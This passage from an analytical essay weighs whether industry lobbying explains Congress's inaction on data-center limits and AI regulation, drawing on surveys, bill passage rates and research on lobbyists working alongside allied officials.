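It also lacks support from either party's leaders, who largely decide what reaches a vote. The public's dislike of data centers is not enough to determine what leaders should do, since someone who opposes one nearby may be happy to see it built in another state.

These explanations may themselves involve lobbying, because companies may have helped persuade the president and the party leaders. Evidence of when leaders took their positions could help show whether lobbying mattered. If a leader leaned toward a halt and changed position after meeting companies, that would support Cama's claim. If leaders opposed a halt from the time Sanders first raised the idea, the later growth in lobbying could not have caused their opposition. Researchers could also compare members of the same party from similar districts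 who heard from many lobbyists with those who heard from few, but they would need members' calendars or interviews.

A president who did not defend the industry would provide another test. New York's governor paused large projects there, which fits the view that the executive's position matters a great deal, but this is only one case.

### Whether lobbying has throttled AI regulation

Tanglis and O'Grady made a broader claim in February 2026, writing that the surge in AI lobbying had "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. They cite the number of lobbyists, the dominance of corporate clients, and Congress's failure to regulate AI meaningfully. Public opinion gives the claim some support. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% of adults, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

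But most proposals fail in Congress whether or not anyone lobbies against them. In 2007 and 2008, it enacted only 4.1% of all bills and joint resolutions. Congress also passed no major AI regulation from 2020 to 2022, before the surge, when AI lobbying was flat according to Public Citizen's figures. One could reply that few people were asking for regulation before ChatGPT, and that lobbying blocked it once more people did.

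In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tries to stop states from regulating AI, which suggests that he would not have welcomed a strict federal law. But opponents of regulation did not get everything they wanted from Congress. Senator Ted Cruz tried to pass a similar limit on the states that year and failed.

Comparing individual bills would help separate the effect of lobbying from ordinary delay. If AI bills that companies fought did worse than similar bills they ignored, lobbying would be a likely cause, but if both died in committee at the same rate, delay would be the better explanation. Researchers would need letters and testimony to identify the bills that companies opposed.

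The claim is harder to apply to data centers. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 over the Data Center Coalition's objections, and the Senate Democrats who blocked it wanted a stricter bill.

### Whether lobbyists inform lawmakers

People who lobby for the industry say much of their work is explaining an unfamiliar business. Leggett's point about new questions supports this description, since a member of Congress with a small staff may know little about how a utility plans for a 500 MW customer. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that outside groups often have the research time that congressional offices lack.

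A lobbyist can inform lawmakers truthfully and still influence them by choosing which facts to mention. For example, a developer can accurately say that a new data center shares the cost of the old grid, but leave out what happens to household bills if the data center closes early. The Coalition argues that publishing a data center's energy use could reveal trade secrets. That may be true, but withholding the figures leaves lawmakers with less information.

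Alternatively, lobbyists may mostly help lawmakers who already agree with them. Baumgartner and colleagues found this to be the usual pattern. Lobbyists and friendly officials work as a team, sharing lists of undecided members and arguments to use on them. About 40% of the advocates in their study were government officials. On this account, the president and many members of Congress support the companies because they already want data centers, and lobbyists make that support more effective without changing many minds.

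Even some of the industry's supporters doubt that it informs people well. Trump said in August that data centers need "a little public relations help", and Guthrie similarly criticized how companies deal with communities.

Records of whom lobbyists met would show whether they spend their time with undecided lawmakers or with allies. Researchers could check the accuracy of what companies told lawmakers about future power use by comparing it with what their data centers later consumed. The annual survey that the Energy Information Administration proposed in November could supply some of the metered data.
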